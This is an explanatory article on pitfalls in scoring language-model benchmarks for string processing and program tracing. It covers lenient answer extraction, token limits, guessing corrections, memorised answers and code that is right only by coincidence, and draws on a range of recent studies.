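A scorer that extracts answers too leniently can record one that the model never gave. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to disprove false mathematical statements. They also tested it on 347 true theorems to see whether it could still recognise true statements.

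If the original scorer found no properly formatted answer, it took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the reply. The untrained model often ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict, so the scorer took a word from the middle of its reasoning. Every theorem in the test was true, so each "true" picked up this way counted as a correct answer.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Permissive scorer | Strict scorer |
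|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86% | 27% |
| Trained to imitate examples | 0% | 0% |
| Then rewarded, with partial credit | 37% | 34% |
| Then rewarded for full success only | 69% | 65% |

The untrained model scores highest with the permissive scorer, so all the training appears to have done harm. With the strict scorer, the model rewarded only for full success is more than twice as accurate as the untrained one. The researchers noticed the problem and used the strict results in their paper.

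The strict scorer correctly rejects unfinished replies, but its 27% is a poor estimate of the untrained model's ability. When the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, that model gave no verdict on 62% of the theorems and wrongly called only 2.6% false. With more tokens, it might have answered correctly on many of the theorems it left without a verdict.

Token limits can distort counting results in the same way. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how long a sequence of identical items can get before a model usually miscounts it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed between 320 and 424 items when replies could run to 8,192 tokens. In another test, with a limit of 128 tokens and reasoning off, it appeared to fail after between 39 and 65 items. Although told to reply with only a number, it wrote out its counting, and the limit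 cut off 400 of its 460 replies.

Researchers can catch cut-off replies by checking how they end. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found that a 256-token limit had cut off two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's replies partway through their reasoning. They turned off the model's thinking mode and collected all its replies again.

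Reply format also makes gains from training harder to interpret. Before training, Zouak's Qwen3-4B scored 13% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, largely because it did not present its answers as the scorer required. Imitation training raised this to 55%. On GSM8K, where the untrained model already used the right format, the score barely changed after the same training, going from 83% to 82%. Wang and colleagues' training on string tasks also produced large gains, but without format-failure rates from before and after, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better string processing.

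### What a score of 3.22% means

Wang and colleagues report a score of 3.22% for DeepSeek-Chat on StringBench, but not how often the scorer failed to find an answer. The model may have been very bad at the tasks, or it may have answered many questions correctly in a form that the scorer did not recognise. For example, a model that was right 40% of the time would score 3.2% if the scorer accepted only 8% of its right answers.

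Scorers sometimes fail to find an answer in nearly all of a model's replies. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that regular expressions failed to find one in 97.6% of the replies that the 1.7-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM gave to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. If those replies counted as wrong, the model could not have scored above 2.4%. The regular expressions failed on almost none of the replies from the 9-billion-parameter version.

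On a four-option multiple-choice test, a score of 2.4% would look suspicious because guessing gives about 25%. String questions usually have no such warning sign. Guessing at a reversed hash will score zero, so a format failure can look just like a lack of ability.

A fault in the connection to a model can also lower its score. Dai and Fan had to exclude two models because the service running them returned an error whenever the instructions required a bare number. The error came with a success status code, so a program that checked only that code would have recorded an empty reply, which the scorer would have marked wrong.

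If false acceptances are rare, as they should be with exact match, 3.22% is a lower limit on how often DeepSeek-Chat was right. Wang and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers can rerun the test and read a sample of the rejected replies. If a random sample of 100 contained no right answers, false rejections would very probably make up less than about 3% of the rejected replies, which would mean the model was rarely right. The main obstacle is that companies update their models, so the one now available under the same name may not be the one they tested.

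### The same letters in a different layout

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, tested how much the layout of a string affects counting. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, random strings made of two letters and asked how many times one of them occurred. They presented the letters in four ways, with 1,000 strings for each range of lengths. These are the results for counting a's among b's:

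| Layout | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, chain of thought | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separators | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Each letter in its own token | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the longer strings, separating the letters raised accuracy from 2.0% to 56.1% with chain of thought, but made little difference when the model had to answer directly. Separating the letters lets the model process each one individually, but it still has to keep count, which requires room to write. Without separators, chain of thought didn't help on the longer strings, probably because the model could not reliably identify the letters.

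In a similar test on StringBench, Wang and colleagues inserted spaces between the characters of the input strings, and under plain instructions the gains were small or absent. Tokens could still be the problem, because GPT-4o-mini also gained very little from spaces on long strings when it answered directly, and StringBench's hashes have at least 32 characters. Spaces were also the least effective of the three separators in most of the counting tests.

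Inserting spaces can also change the question. "lantern" has seven characters, but "l a n t e r n" has 13, so the prompt needs to specify which spaces to ignore. If the model reverses the spaced version and leaves the spaces in, exact match will reject "n r e t n a l".

The effect extends beyond counting to string reversal. When GPT-4o-mini used chain of thought to reverse random strings of 15 to 20 characters, it succeeded 2.5% of the time with ordinary strings and 20.1% of the time when the characters were in a list.

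### Layout still matters in 2026

Dai and Fan's study shows that newer models are also sensitive to layout. Its prompt asks how many times an item, such as the letter a, occurs in a sequence that contains nothing else except separators. The researchers start with one item and add more, and they define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. They ran 16 commercially served models on 11 versions of the task, changing either the repeated item or the separator. The table gives the capacities of five of them for the letter a:

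| Model | Comma | Space | Section sign (§) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 45 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 42 | 19 |

Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs. Capacities vary somewhat between runs, but a second run with commas still gave 64, more than three times 19. Section signs had almost no effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5.

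Token count does not explain these differences. For one model, the section sign added only a tenth of a token per item but cut its capacity by three-quarters. Across all 16 models, tokens per item accounted for about 1% of the variation within each model's results. Dai and Fan conclude that the form of the text matters in some other way, but they do not identify how.

The ranking of models was similar in most versions of the task, because differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and differences between versions for only 6%. The remaining 18% came from run-to-run noise and from versions affecting models differently. GPT-5.4 was an exception to the stable ranking, as it had the third-highest capacity of the 16 models with commas but the tenth-highest with section signs.

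Layout matters more when models are close in ability. In a separate group of six open models, whose typical capacities were within a factor of three of each other, the model accounted for 39% of the variance and the version of the task for 30%. Testing with a single layout is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it can easily rank two similar models in the wrong order.

Other prompt changes had less effect. Seven models gave the count in words when told to, and their average capacity was about the same as with digits. On one commercial service, adding as many as 20,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the question did not change any tested reply.

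The language of the prompt can also affect the score. Yeom and colleagues gave ten open models the same questions in six languages and varied the language they requested for the answer. When the question and answer languages both changed from English to another language, six of the 45 model pairs swapped places on accuracy. Faulty translations may explain part of this, since reviewers found major defects in 38 of the 144 translated items they checked from one of the three benchmarks.

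### Whether format should count

Some benchmark designers may want to penalise format failures, because users need models that can follow a format. If a company's software expects JSON, a correct answer written as an ordinary sentence may be useless or even crash the program, so the company needs a model that rarely breaks the required format.

But someone who asks a chatbot to count letters can understand "There are 3". *EuroLLM-22B* recommends testing format separately and keeping small differences, such as bold type, from affecting the results of other tests. A single score that combines correctness and format suits only users who need both, and it doesn't show them which one failed.

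The better solution is to report the two separately, as the exact-output study does:

| | Required format | Another format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4,085 | 276 |
| Wrong answer | 5,835 | 955 |

A reader can calculate from these four numbers that 39.1% of replies were right, 89.0% followed the format and 36.6% did both. A company that needs JSON can use the 36.6% figure, and a researcher studying how well models predict a program's output can use the 39.1% figure.

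Designers also have to decide how to treat replies with no readable answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them from its accuracy figures. In a hand-checked sample of 500 replies, the scorer failed on 1.3%, mostly because the model gave contradictory answers, buried its answer in thousands of tokens or repeated a character endlessly. The paper argues that excluding these replies is justified because the model is at fault. That is a better reason to count them as wrong, since a user would get no usable answer. The choice hardly matters at 1.3%, but a model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 unreadable replies would score 60% if the unreadable replies counted as wrong and 75% if they were excluded.

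A scorer is easier to judge when its designers report which rule found each answer, as Yeom and colleagues do for 345,600 multiple-choice replies. Their main patterns found an answer in 94.1% of replies, a looser rule found one in another 4.3%, and the scorer could extract no answer from 1.5%. No model's failure rate exceeded 4.2%, so extraction failures cannot explain a large gap between two models.

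Designers can also make extraction easier by requiring a bare answer, as CharBench does. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, 33 teams tried chain of thought and none of the top six kept it, partly because the extra text made answers harder to extract. For string tasks, however, leaving out the written steps would reduce accuracy too much. Designers can instead let the model write as much as it needs and then give its answer on a marked final line, provided the token limit is high enough for it to reach that line.

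To measure the effect of wording, designers can put the same string into several versions of the question. StringBench already has three templates for each program, so its designers could report each model's accuracy on each template as well as the average. The answer key stays the same, and the only extra work is running the models more often. The designers could test layouts the same way, as long as the question makes clear which characters belong to the string. If the ranking of two models changes from one version to another, the results don't establish which is better at processing strings.

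## Whether a right answer shows correct reasoning

If a model answers that "strawberry" has three r's, it may have gone through the word letter by letter, or the question may have appeared many times in its training data. Exact match gives the same credit either way. This applies to StringBench, because Wang and colleagues compare only a model's final output with the key.

A model can get a string question right in four ways without carrying out the procedure correctly. It can guess from a small set of possible answers, give an answer that is common for that kind of question, recall an answer from its training data, or make two mistakes that cancel out. A computed answer key doesn't prevent any of these. Researchers can test a reply that consists of code by running it on other strings, but they can't do this with a bare answer.

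### Guessing

Guessing can raise scores on yes-or-no tasks but not on string reversal tasks. A model that guesses evenly between yes and no on "Does this hash start with '5f'?" will be right 50% of the time. To reverse a 32-character hash by guessing, a model would have to pick the right one of 16 characters 32 times in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

Suppose a model can answer a share k of the yes-or-no questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Then:

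score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

k = 2 × score − 1

If guesses are right half the time, a score of 80% would mean that the model could answer 60% of the questions and guessed right on half of the other 40%. For a task with chance rate g, the share of questions the model could answer is k = (score − g) ÷ (1 − g).

The correction matters most for weak models. Wang and colleagues do not report what share of StringBench consists of yes-or-no questions. If it were 5%, a model that guessed on those questions and failed all the others would score 2.5%, not far below DeepSeek-Chat's 3.22%.

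Designers can make guessing less effective by asking each yes-or-no question about two strings, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no, and giving credit only if the model gets both right. Random guessing then earns credit 25% of the time instead of 50%, and a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

### Common answers

Models sometimes favor one answer when they guess, and one answer is sometimes right more often than the others. If a designer picks a hash and a two-character prefix at random, the hash will start with that prefix only once in 256 times on average. A model that always answers "no" will then score 99.6%, and the correction for even guessing lowers this only to 99.2%. A better value for g is the score of the best constant answer, which lowers the model's corrected score to zero.

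*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) found that some small models give the same answer almost every time when they count letters. It tested open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", taking the most likely next token as the answer. The true counts were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, so chance accuracy was 33%, and most models scored close to that.

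The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, whatever the word. The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts. After instruction tuning, most of the models alternated between 1 and 2, and accuracy stayed at around 40%.

A less careful test could have made the same models look competent. If a designer picks a word and then one of its letters at random, a model that always answers 1 will often be right. In "strawberry", for example, seven of the eight different letters occur only once. Reporting accuracy separately for each true count would reveal this, because the model would score 100% where the count is 1 and 0% for every other count.

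Wrong answers can be misleading too. Datta and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the letter count from the models' internal activity as they processed the word. On words not seen in training, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time in most stages of processing. The count was often present even when the model answered incorrectly, so the models apparently encoded information about the letters that they did not use in their answers.

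These models had to answer with a single token, so the results are weak evidence about larger models that can spell a word out first, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the shopping-agent study.

A model can also earn credit by copying the input. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, left palindromes out of a word-reversal test because a model could get "level" right by repeating it. This was sensible, since both of the small models they tested consistently wrote the words forwards and scored 0%.

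### Recalled answers

Counting the r's in "strawberry" is the best-known question in the field, which makes it a poor test. Rabe and colleagues report that by November 2025 the leading models answered it correctly when asked directly but could still fail on slight variants. For example, Gemini miscounted when the researchers added an extra r to the word and a distracting remark in parentheses. ChatGPT and Claude also made mistakes on variants. The researchers present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the original question.

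The evidence is anecdotal. Rabe and colleagues chose the failures from a few attempts to trip the models up, so the screenshots do not show how often variants fail. A model could also have memorised the answer to "strawberry" without special training, because so many web pages discuss it. But the contrast between "strawberry" and its variants is hard to explain if the models were counting letters the same way in both cases, and it is a good reason to ignore "strawberry" when judging a model.

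Recall also affects questions with many possible answers. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions to competition problems in which a model makes a broken argument and then jumps to the right answer. On AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, luck is an unlikely explanation. The researchers asked the models for the answer without any steps and checked whether the right one was among the models' most likely answers. It was there more often for problems with such a jump than for problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. This result is consistent with recall, although a model might also work out some answers without writing anything down.

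String benchmarks can prevent models from recalling answers by using new random strings or invented words. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning made no mistakes on the invented words in the shopping-agent study, so recall cannot explain every correct answer from recent models.

### Errors that cancel

Two errors can cancel out and produce the right answer. In the StringBench question about "dc", the correct answer is 12. A model that counts from 1 would get 13, but if it also skips a character, it will answer 12 and be marked correct.

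Errors can cancel in this way when the answer is a small number. They are very unlikely to cancel in a reversed hash, because every character has to be right. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also make a small calculation mistake and still pick the right answer because it is the nearest option. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reports that this happened in about 1% of the faulty replies from some models. Guessing was a much larger problem. On one set of true-or-false questions, about 96% of the faulty replies from Google's Gemma had the right answer with wrong reasoning.

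### How often right answers have faulty steps

Estimates of how many right answers follow faulty reasoning range from almost none to more than two-thirds. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyses 10,734 replies from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with reasoning that scored below 0.8 on the study's quality scale. The percentages depend on that cut-off, and a correct answer with a score below it was not necessarily lucky.

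In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) had experts read the models' reasoning instead. They asked nine models to predict the outputs of 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Most of the models had up to five attempts and were told when an attempt was wrong. Three experts, who did not know which model had written each reply, judged whether the steps behind each right answer correctly described the program's behaviour.

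| Model | Right predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 55.1% |

For the strongest models, a right answer nearly always came with a sound explanation. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that these models may have seen the problems in training, and a model that has memorised a solution may also be able to explain it well.

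To test this, they rewrote the programs without changing what the code does. When they replaced the variable names with meaningless ones, GPT-5.2 did as well as before, at 98.5%, but Gemini 3 fell to 68.1%. The drop is surprising because the experts had found almost no faults in Gemini 3's explanations.

A different rewrite, which moves the last iterations of a loop outside it, appears to have lowered scores much more. GPT-5.2 fell to 29.0% and Gemini 3 to 29.6%. These figures look less trustworthy because all nine models kept between about a quarter and a third of their original scores. That would happen if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be rewritten this way and the others counted as failures. The renaming test is better evidence because almost every program has variables to rename.

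### Long inputs and values partway through

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the October 2026 study, uses several related questions about each program instead of reading explanations, so that a model with a lucky or memorised answer to one question would probably get another wrong.

They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most were contest solutions, and the rest were textbook algorithms and a routine from the NetworkX library. Each case has four questions:

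- What does the program print for an input that makes it run briefly?
- What does it print for an input that makes it run longer?
- On the longer input, what values do certain variables have partway through a loop?
- What values do they have just after the loop ends?

For example, one program keeps a running total as it goes through a string of 1,002 zeros and ones. After 501 characters, the total is 63,250 and two other variables are both 500. When the loop ends, the total is 251,502 and the other two variables are both 2. A model has to give all three values to get either of the last two questions right.

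The researchers tested four model families in seven settings, with no tools and no way to run the code.

| Model | Reasoning | Short run, output | Long run, output | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
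| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The four models with high reasoning look similar in the first column, where only 11 points separate them, but the gap is 49 points on the values inside the loop. A benchmark with only short runs would have missed most of this difference.

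The bottom row looks like guesswork. Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off never got the intermediate values right, and it did about equally well on shorter and longer runs, though a model that traced programs step by step should do worse on longer ones. Contest programs often print "Yes" or "No", so a model can guess some outputs correctly, but it can hardly guess several numbers at once. This explanation remains a conjecture because the study does not break the results down by type of answer.

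The researchers also compared short and long runs of the same Python program. In 2,397 such pairs, a model got only the short run right 528 times and only the long run right 147 times. Accuracy was about 16 points higher on the short runs, with a 95% range of 12 to 20.

The researchers warn against concluding that models trace programs step by step and lose their place on long runs. Besides lengthening the run, a longer input can send the program down different branches, involve larger numbers and produce a longer answer. The questions about variables use a modified program and require a structured reply. A model may follow each step, work out a formula or recognise a familiar algorithm, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these strategies. The researchers also could not measure how many of the programs the models had seen before.

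One of their own analyses also counts against the simple explanation. If a model made mistakes at a constant low rate per step, doubling the number of steps would nearly double its errors. The researchers found that each doubling raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, with a margin of uncertainty that included no increase, after adjusting for question type, program source, model and the peak amount of data the program held. The programs differ in many other ways, so this does not rule out step-by-step tracing, but trace length is a poor guide to which questions a model will fail.

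### Checking every step

Requiring a model to write down each step of a procedure, and checking every one, is a more direct test of whether it can carry the procedure out. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) does this with simple, automatically generated Python programs. The programs can add, subtract, compare values for equality, change lists, and use loops and conditions. For each step, the model must give the line number and any variable that changes, with its new value. The answer key is a record of the program's actual run.

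The prompt includes four worked examples of the same program on other inputs, so the model does not have to work out the format. Sun and colleagues report the share of traces with no errors and the number of correct steps before the first error. They tested 20 models on 2,000 traces, divided into four groups that averaged 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps per trace.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 95.1% of its traces fully correct when it could think first, compared with 76.4% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. These models are old, but the effect of length is still informative. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, got over 95% right in the shortest group and 82% in the longest. If its errors were independent, 82% over 246 steps would mean about one mistake in every 1,200 steps.

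Some of the errors that led to a score of zero were minor. GPT-4o often left out the final check of a loop's condition, which ends the loop. This makes the trace incomplete without changing any values, so the model could still have given the right final answer. Other common errors, such as dropping or repeating items when copying a list, did change values.

String benchmarks could use the same method. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model could write each letter with a running total, and a program could check every line. This would catch lucky guesses and errors that cancel out. However, it would test whether the model can follow a prescribed procedure, so a model that used a different valid method would fail.

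### What goes wrong in failed traces

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) classifies the mistakes reasoning models make when they predict a program's output. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet on 427 programs with 12 inputs each. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input. They then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the errors into nine types. The share given below for each type is out of the roughly 1,400 failures on valid inputs.

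| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 48% | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 9% | Treating two neighbouring positions as one |
| Misreporting the final output | 8% | Reaching "aaayyyaba" but answering "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipping statements | 8% | Leaving out updates inside a loop |
| Failing to check facts or logic | 7% | Accepting 2,639 as prime, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
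| Misreading the input | 7% | Getting the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 6% | Recording two different characters as equal |
| Misjudging a built-in function | 4% | Getting the result of Python's `split` wrong |
| Hallucination | 2% | Inventing large numbers instead of computing them |

In the third row, the model carries out the steps correctly but is marked wrong because it miscopies the result. A score based on final answers understates how well the model reasoned in those cases.

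The researchers examined only wrong answers, so the study cannot show how often right answers follow faulty steps. Replies that scored full marks could easily contain some of the same errors, such as a skipped update that happens not to affect the output.

### When only the answer matters

Someone who needs a string reversed has little reason to care how the model did it. If the strings in a test resemble the ones users will supply, accuracy on the test predicts well how often users will get a right answer, whatever method the model uses. Researchers who want to estimate ability from yes-or-no items still need to correct for guessing, but the prediction for users doesn't need that correction.

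A model may also take a valid shortcut. In the program that goes through zeros and ones, the long input is "01" repeated 501 times. The running total after one, two, three and four repetitions is 2, 6, 12 and 20, or 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5. A model that finds this pattern can multiply 501 by 502 and get 251,502 without processing all 1,002 characters. Most people would call that better reasoning than tracing every step, but a scorer that required a full trace would reject it.

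Following every step can also be less accurate than reasoning freely. *CWM* (2025) describes a model that Meta trained partly on records of real program runs. On CRUXEval's output questions, it scored 88% when it wrote out the execution line by line and 94.0% when it could reason freely. Before its final stage of training, the model did best with the line-by-line method, so the better method depends on the training.

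The written steps may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that models often reach correct solutions after writing invalid steps, and that models trained on deliberately corrupted steps could outperform those trained on correct ones. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that this is unsurprising because developers usually reward models only for the final answer. So when an expert finds a flaw in the steps, the explanation is wrong, but the model may still have computed the answer properly.

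However, the steps sometimes matter. Abdollahi and colleagues took 439 replies with computation errors, supplied the correct result for the step that had gone wrong, and asked the models to continue from there. The error disappeared in 258 cases. Some of the models might have corrected themselves on a second attempt anyway, and the study has no comparison group to rule this out. Still, the result suggests that the models often relied on the numbers they had written.

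How a model gets its answer matters most when users' strings differ from those in the test. Testing it on new and longer strings reveals its limits more reliably than reading the steps in its explanation.

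## Whether correct code shows correct reasoning

A model can also answer a string question by writing a program. If asked to reverse "lantern", it may reply `"lantern"[::-1]`, which a Python interpreter evaluates to "nretnal". This tests a different ability from reversing the string directly.

To reverse "lantern" into "nretnal" directly, a model has to know which letters the word's tokens contain and write all seven in the opposite order. To write the code, it has to recognise that the request is for a reversal, know that `[::-1]` reverses a string in Python, and copy "lantern" into the program. The interpreter then reverses the characters, and would do so just as reliably for a million of them. A program-of-thought score therefore mainly measures how well a model translates English requests into code. In StringBench, GPT-4o wrote the questions by translating code into English, so the model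 being tested is translating them back.

If a chatbot can run code, its users need it to write correct code. But writing correct code is no evidence that the model can process strings without tools, just as using a calculator correctly does not show that someone can do long division.

### Why GPT-4o's code failed on random strings

Wang and colleagues found that program of thought raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on StringBench from 45.31% to 62.08%. With this method, GPT-4o scored 49.06% on random strings, compared with 98.61% for people writing Python. If the 62.08% average weights the three datasets equally, as the human average does, GPT-4o averaged about 69% on the other two.

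These scores are low for a method in which an interpreter computes the answer, so the first thing to check is whether an interpreter ran the code. In the usual form of program of thought, it does, and its output is the answer. If the model has to state the output itself, it still has to process the characters, and poor results on random strings are to be expected. The two procedures can't be told apart from the accuracy figures. Anyone who reruns the test with the code that Wang and colleagues released can confirm which one they used and record whether each program crashed or printed a wrong answer.

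If the code did run, the tasks themselves probably don't explain the extra failures on random strings. People writing Python did as well on random strings as on hashes and multilingual text, so the programs were no harder to write. Unstated conventions may have caused failures in all three datasets, but they can't explain much of the difference between datasets, because counting from 0 or from 1 matters as much in a hash as in a random string.

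The remaining possible explanation is that the model miscopied the strings. A person can paste a string into a program, but a model has to write it out token by token, and a single wrong character can make a correct program return a wrong answer. GPT-4o would have had to miscopy about 28% of the random strings to account for the whole 20-point difference. If each string had 50 characters, one error in every 150 characters would be enough.

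Random strings are also awkward to write in Python, where backslashes and quotation marks have special meanings:

| Characters in the question | Code the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `k\n7` | `s = "k\n7"` | Python stores three characters instead of four: k, a line break and 7 |
| `k\\7` | `s = "k\\7"` | Python stores three characters instead of four: k, one backslash and 7 |
| `k"7` | `s = "k"7"` | The program stops with a syntax error |

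The model can avoid these mistakes by adding a backslash before each troublesome character, which is called escaping. Hashes never need it, and ordinary sentences rarely do. But a string of 50 characters drawn at random from the 95 on a standard American keyboard will contain a backslash or a double quotation mark about two times in three. Not all of these cause errors, but escaping mistakes alone could explain a good part of the difference.

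The evidence on plain copying mistakes is mixed. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models by giving them lists of 28-digit decimals and asking for Python code that contained every number exactly. For lists of 100 numbers, 41% of the replies were perfect, but none of the 4,400 replies for lists of 300 or 500 numbers were.

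However, those failures may have little to do with copying individual digits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B copied all 100 numbers correctly every time. Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, did so in 94.5% of its replies, while Mistral Large, with 123 billion, never did. The smaller model is unlikely to be that much better at copying digits. Many of the failures could be due to limits on reply length or to models abbreviating long lists. Haque and colleagues also suspect that a length limit affected replies for the longest lists.

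In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well leading models copy strings of lowercase letters. The models copied single random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter, writing too many letters or stopping early. In a random string, the last few letters copied usually occur in only one place in the original, so they identify the letter that comes next. In a run of several hundred a's, the last few letters match almost everywhere, so they don't show how many are left to copy.

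Miscopying is therefore unlikely to explain a current model's failures on random strings, though it could explain GPT-4o's in 2024. The study used only letters, so it did not measure how often models make escaping mistakes.

Designers can remove both problems by asking for a function, such as `def f(s): return s[::-1]`, and having the test program supply the string. Comparing this score with the score for complete programs would show how many failures come from writing the string.

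### What training on string questions teaches

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on string questions. Average accuracy rose by at least 38.80 points, more than twice the 16.77 points that GPT-4o gained from program of thought.

The training may have made the models better at processing strings, but a model that practises on a benchmark's own questions can also learn which code each wording calls for. It could learn that "index" means counting from 0, that "every 4th character from the start" includes the first, and that "the leading characters in '5f'" means using `lstrip`. Its score would then rise even if it handled characters no better than before.

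A random split between training and test questions would make this easy. If a fifth of StringBench were held back as the test set, a typical task would have about 33 training questions and eight test questions. The test questions would use new strings but repeat the programs and most of the wording from training.

*The Imitation Game* offers a rough comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without using any StringBench questions, and its score on the benchmark rose by 13.3 points. The models and training methods differ, so the difference between the two gains does not measure the effect of familiarity. Still, familiarity with the benchmark's programs probably contributed something to the larger gain.

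A better test would keep whole tasks out of the training set. If a model trained on reversing and replacing also improves at slicing, it has probably learned something general about strings. Learning Python's conventions can be useful too, since a programmer wants a model that counts from 0. But the same training could raise the model's score while making it less helpful to someone who counts from 1.

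### Code that is right by coincidence

Code is right by coincidence when it gives the right answer on the strings in the test but follows a procedure that fails on others. Suppose a question asks for the spaces at both ends of a string to be removed, and the test string is `" cat "`. At least four programs return "cat", but they differ on other strings:

| Program | `" cat "` | `" big cat "` | `"  cat  "` |
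|---|---|---|---|
| `s.strip()` | `"cat"` | `"big cat"` | `"cat"` |
| `s.replace(" ", "")` | `"cat"` | `"bigcat"` | `"cat"` |
| `s[1:-1]` | `"cat"` | `"big cat"` | `" cat "` |
| `"cat"` | `"cat"` | `"cat"` | `"cat"` |

The `replace` program deletes every space, including the one between "big" and "cat". The slice `s[1:-1]` removes only one character from each end, so it fails when there are two spaces. The last program ignores its input and always returns the same word. A benchmark that checks only `" cat "` marks all four programs correct, but adding the other two strings rules out every program except `strip`.

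Software that learns string programs from examples has the same problem. Excel's Flash Fill infers a program from one or two results that a user has typed, then uses it to fill in the rest of the column. Many different programs can match so few examples, so Flash Fill has to choose one, and users sometimes need to correct it with another example.

The number of strings needed depends on how often the right and wrong programs differ. If they agree on a fraction a of random strings, the wrong program passes n random tests with probability aⁿ. For hashes that start with "5f", `lstrip` and `removeprefix` agree seven times in eight. A model that used the wrong one would pass ten random tests about 26% of the time, and 35 tests would bring this below 1%. One well-chosen hash, such as one starting with "5ff", is enough to tell them apart.

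In *DatalogBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much adding inputs helps tests catch wrong programs. In each of the benchmark's 136 tasks, a model turns an English question into a program in Datalog, a language for logical queries. To check the tests, they made 1,521 altered versions of the correct programs, for instance by deleting a rule or a condition. With one input per task, the tests caught 1,246 of these (82%). With all the inputs, which still averaged fewer than two per task, they caught 1,440 (95%). Some of the remaining 81 may be equivalent to the originals, in which case no input could expose them.

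The study also shows that models produce such code in practice. Two coding agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Claude Opus 5, could revise their programs after seeing the results on an example input. Both sometimes submitted a program that was right on the example and wrong on the hidden inputs.

Designers of string benchmarks with computed answers can add hidden inputs with little extra work. If models reply with functions, the designers can run each function on the strings from the task's other questions, whose answers are already in the answer key.

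Testing on more strings cannot determine what the question means. In Python, `strip()` removes spaces, tabs and line breaks, while `strip(" ")` removes only spaces. The two give different results on a string that ends in a tab, but the designer still has to decide which one the question asks for.

### Writing code that works and tracing it

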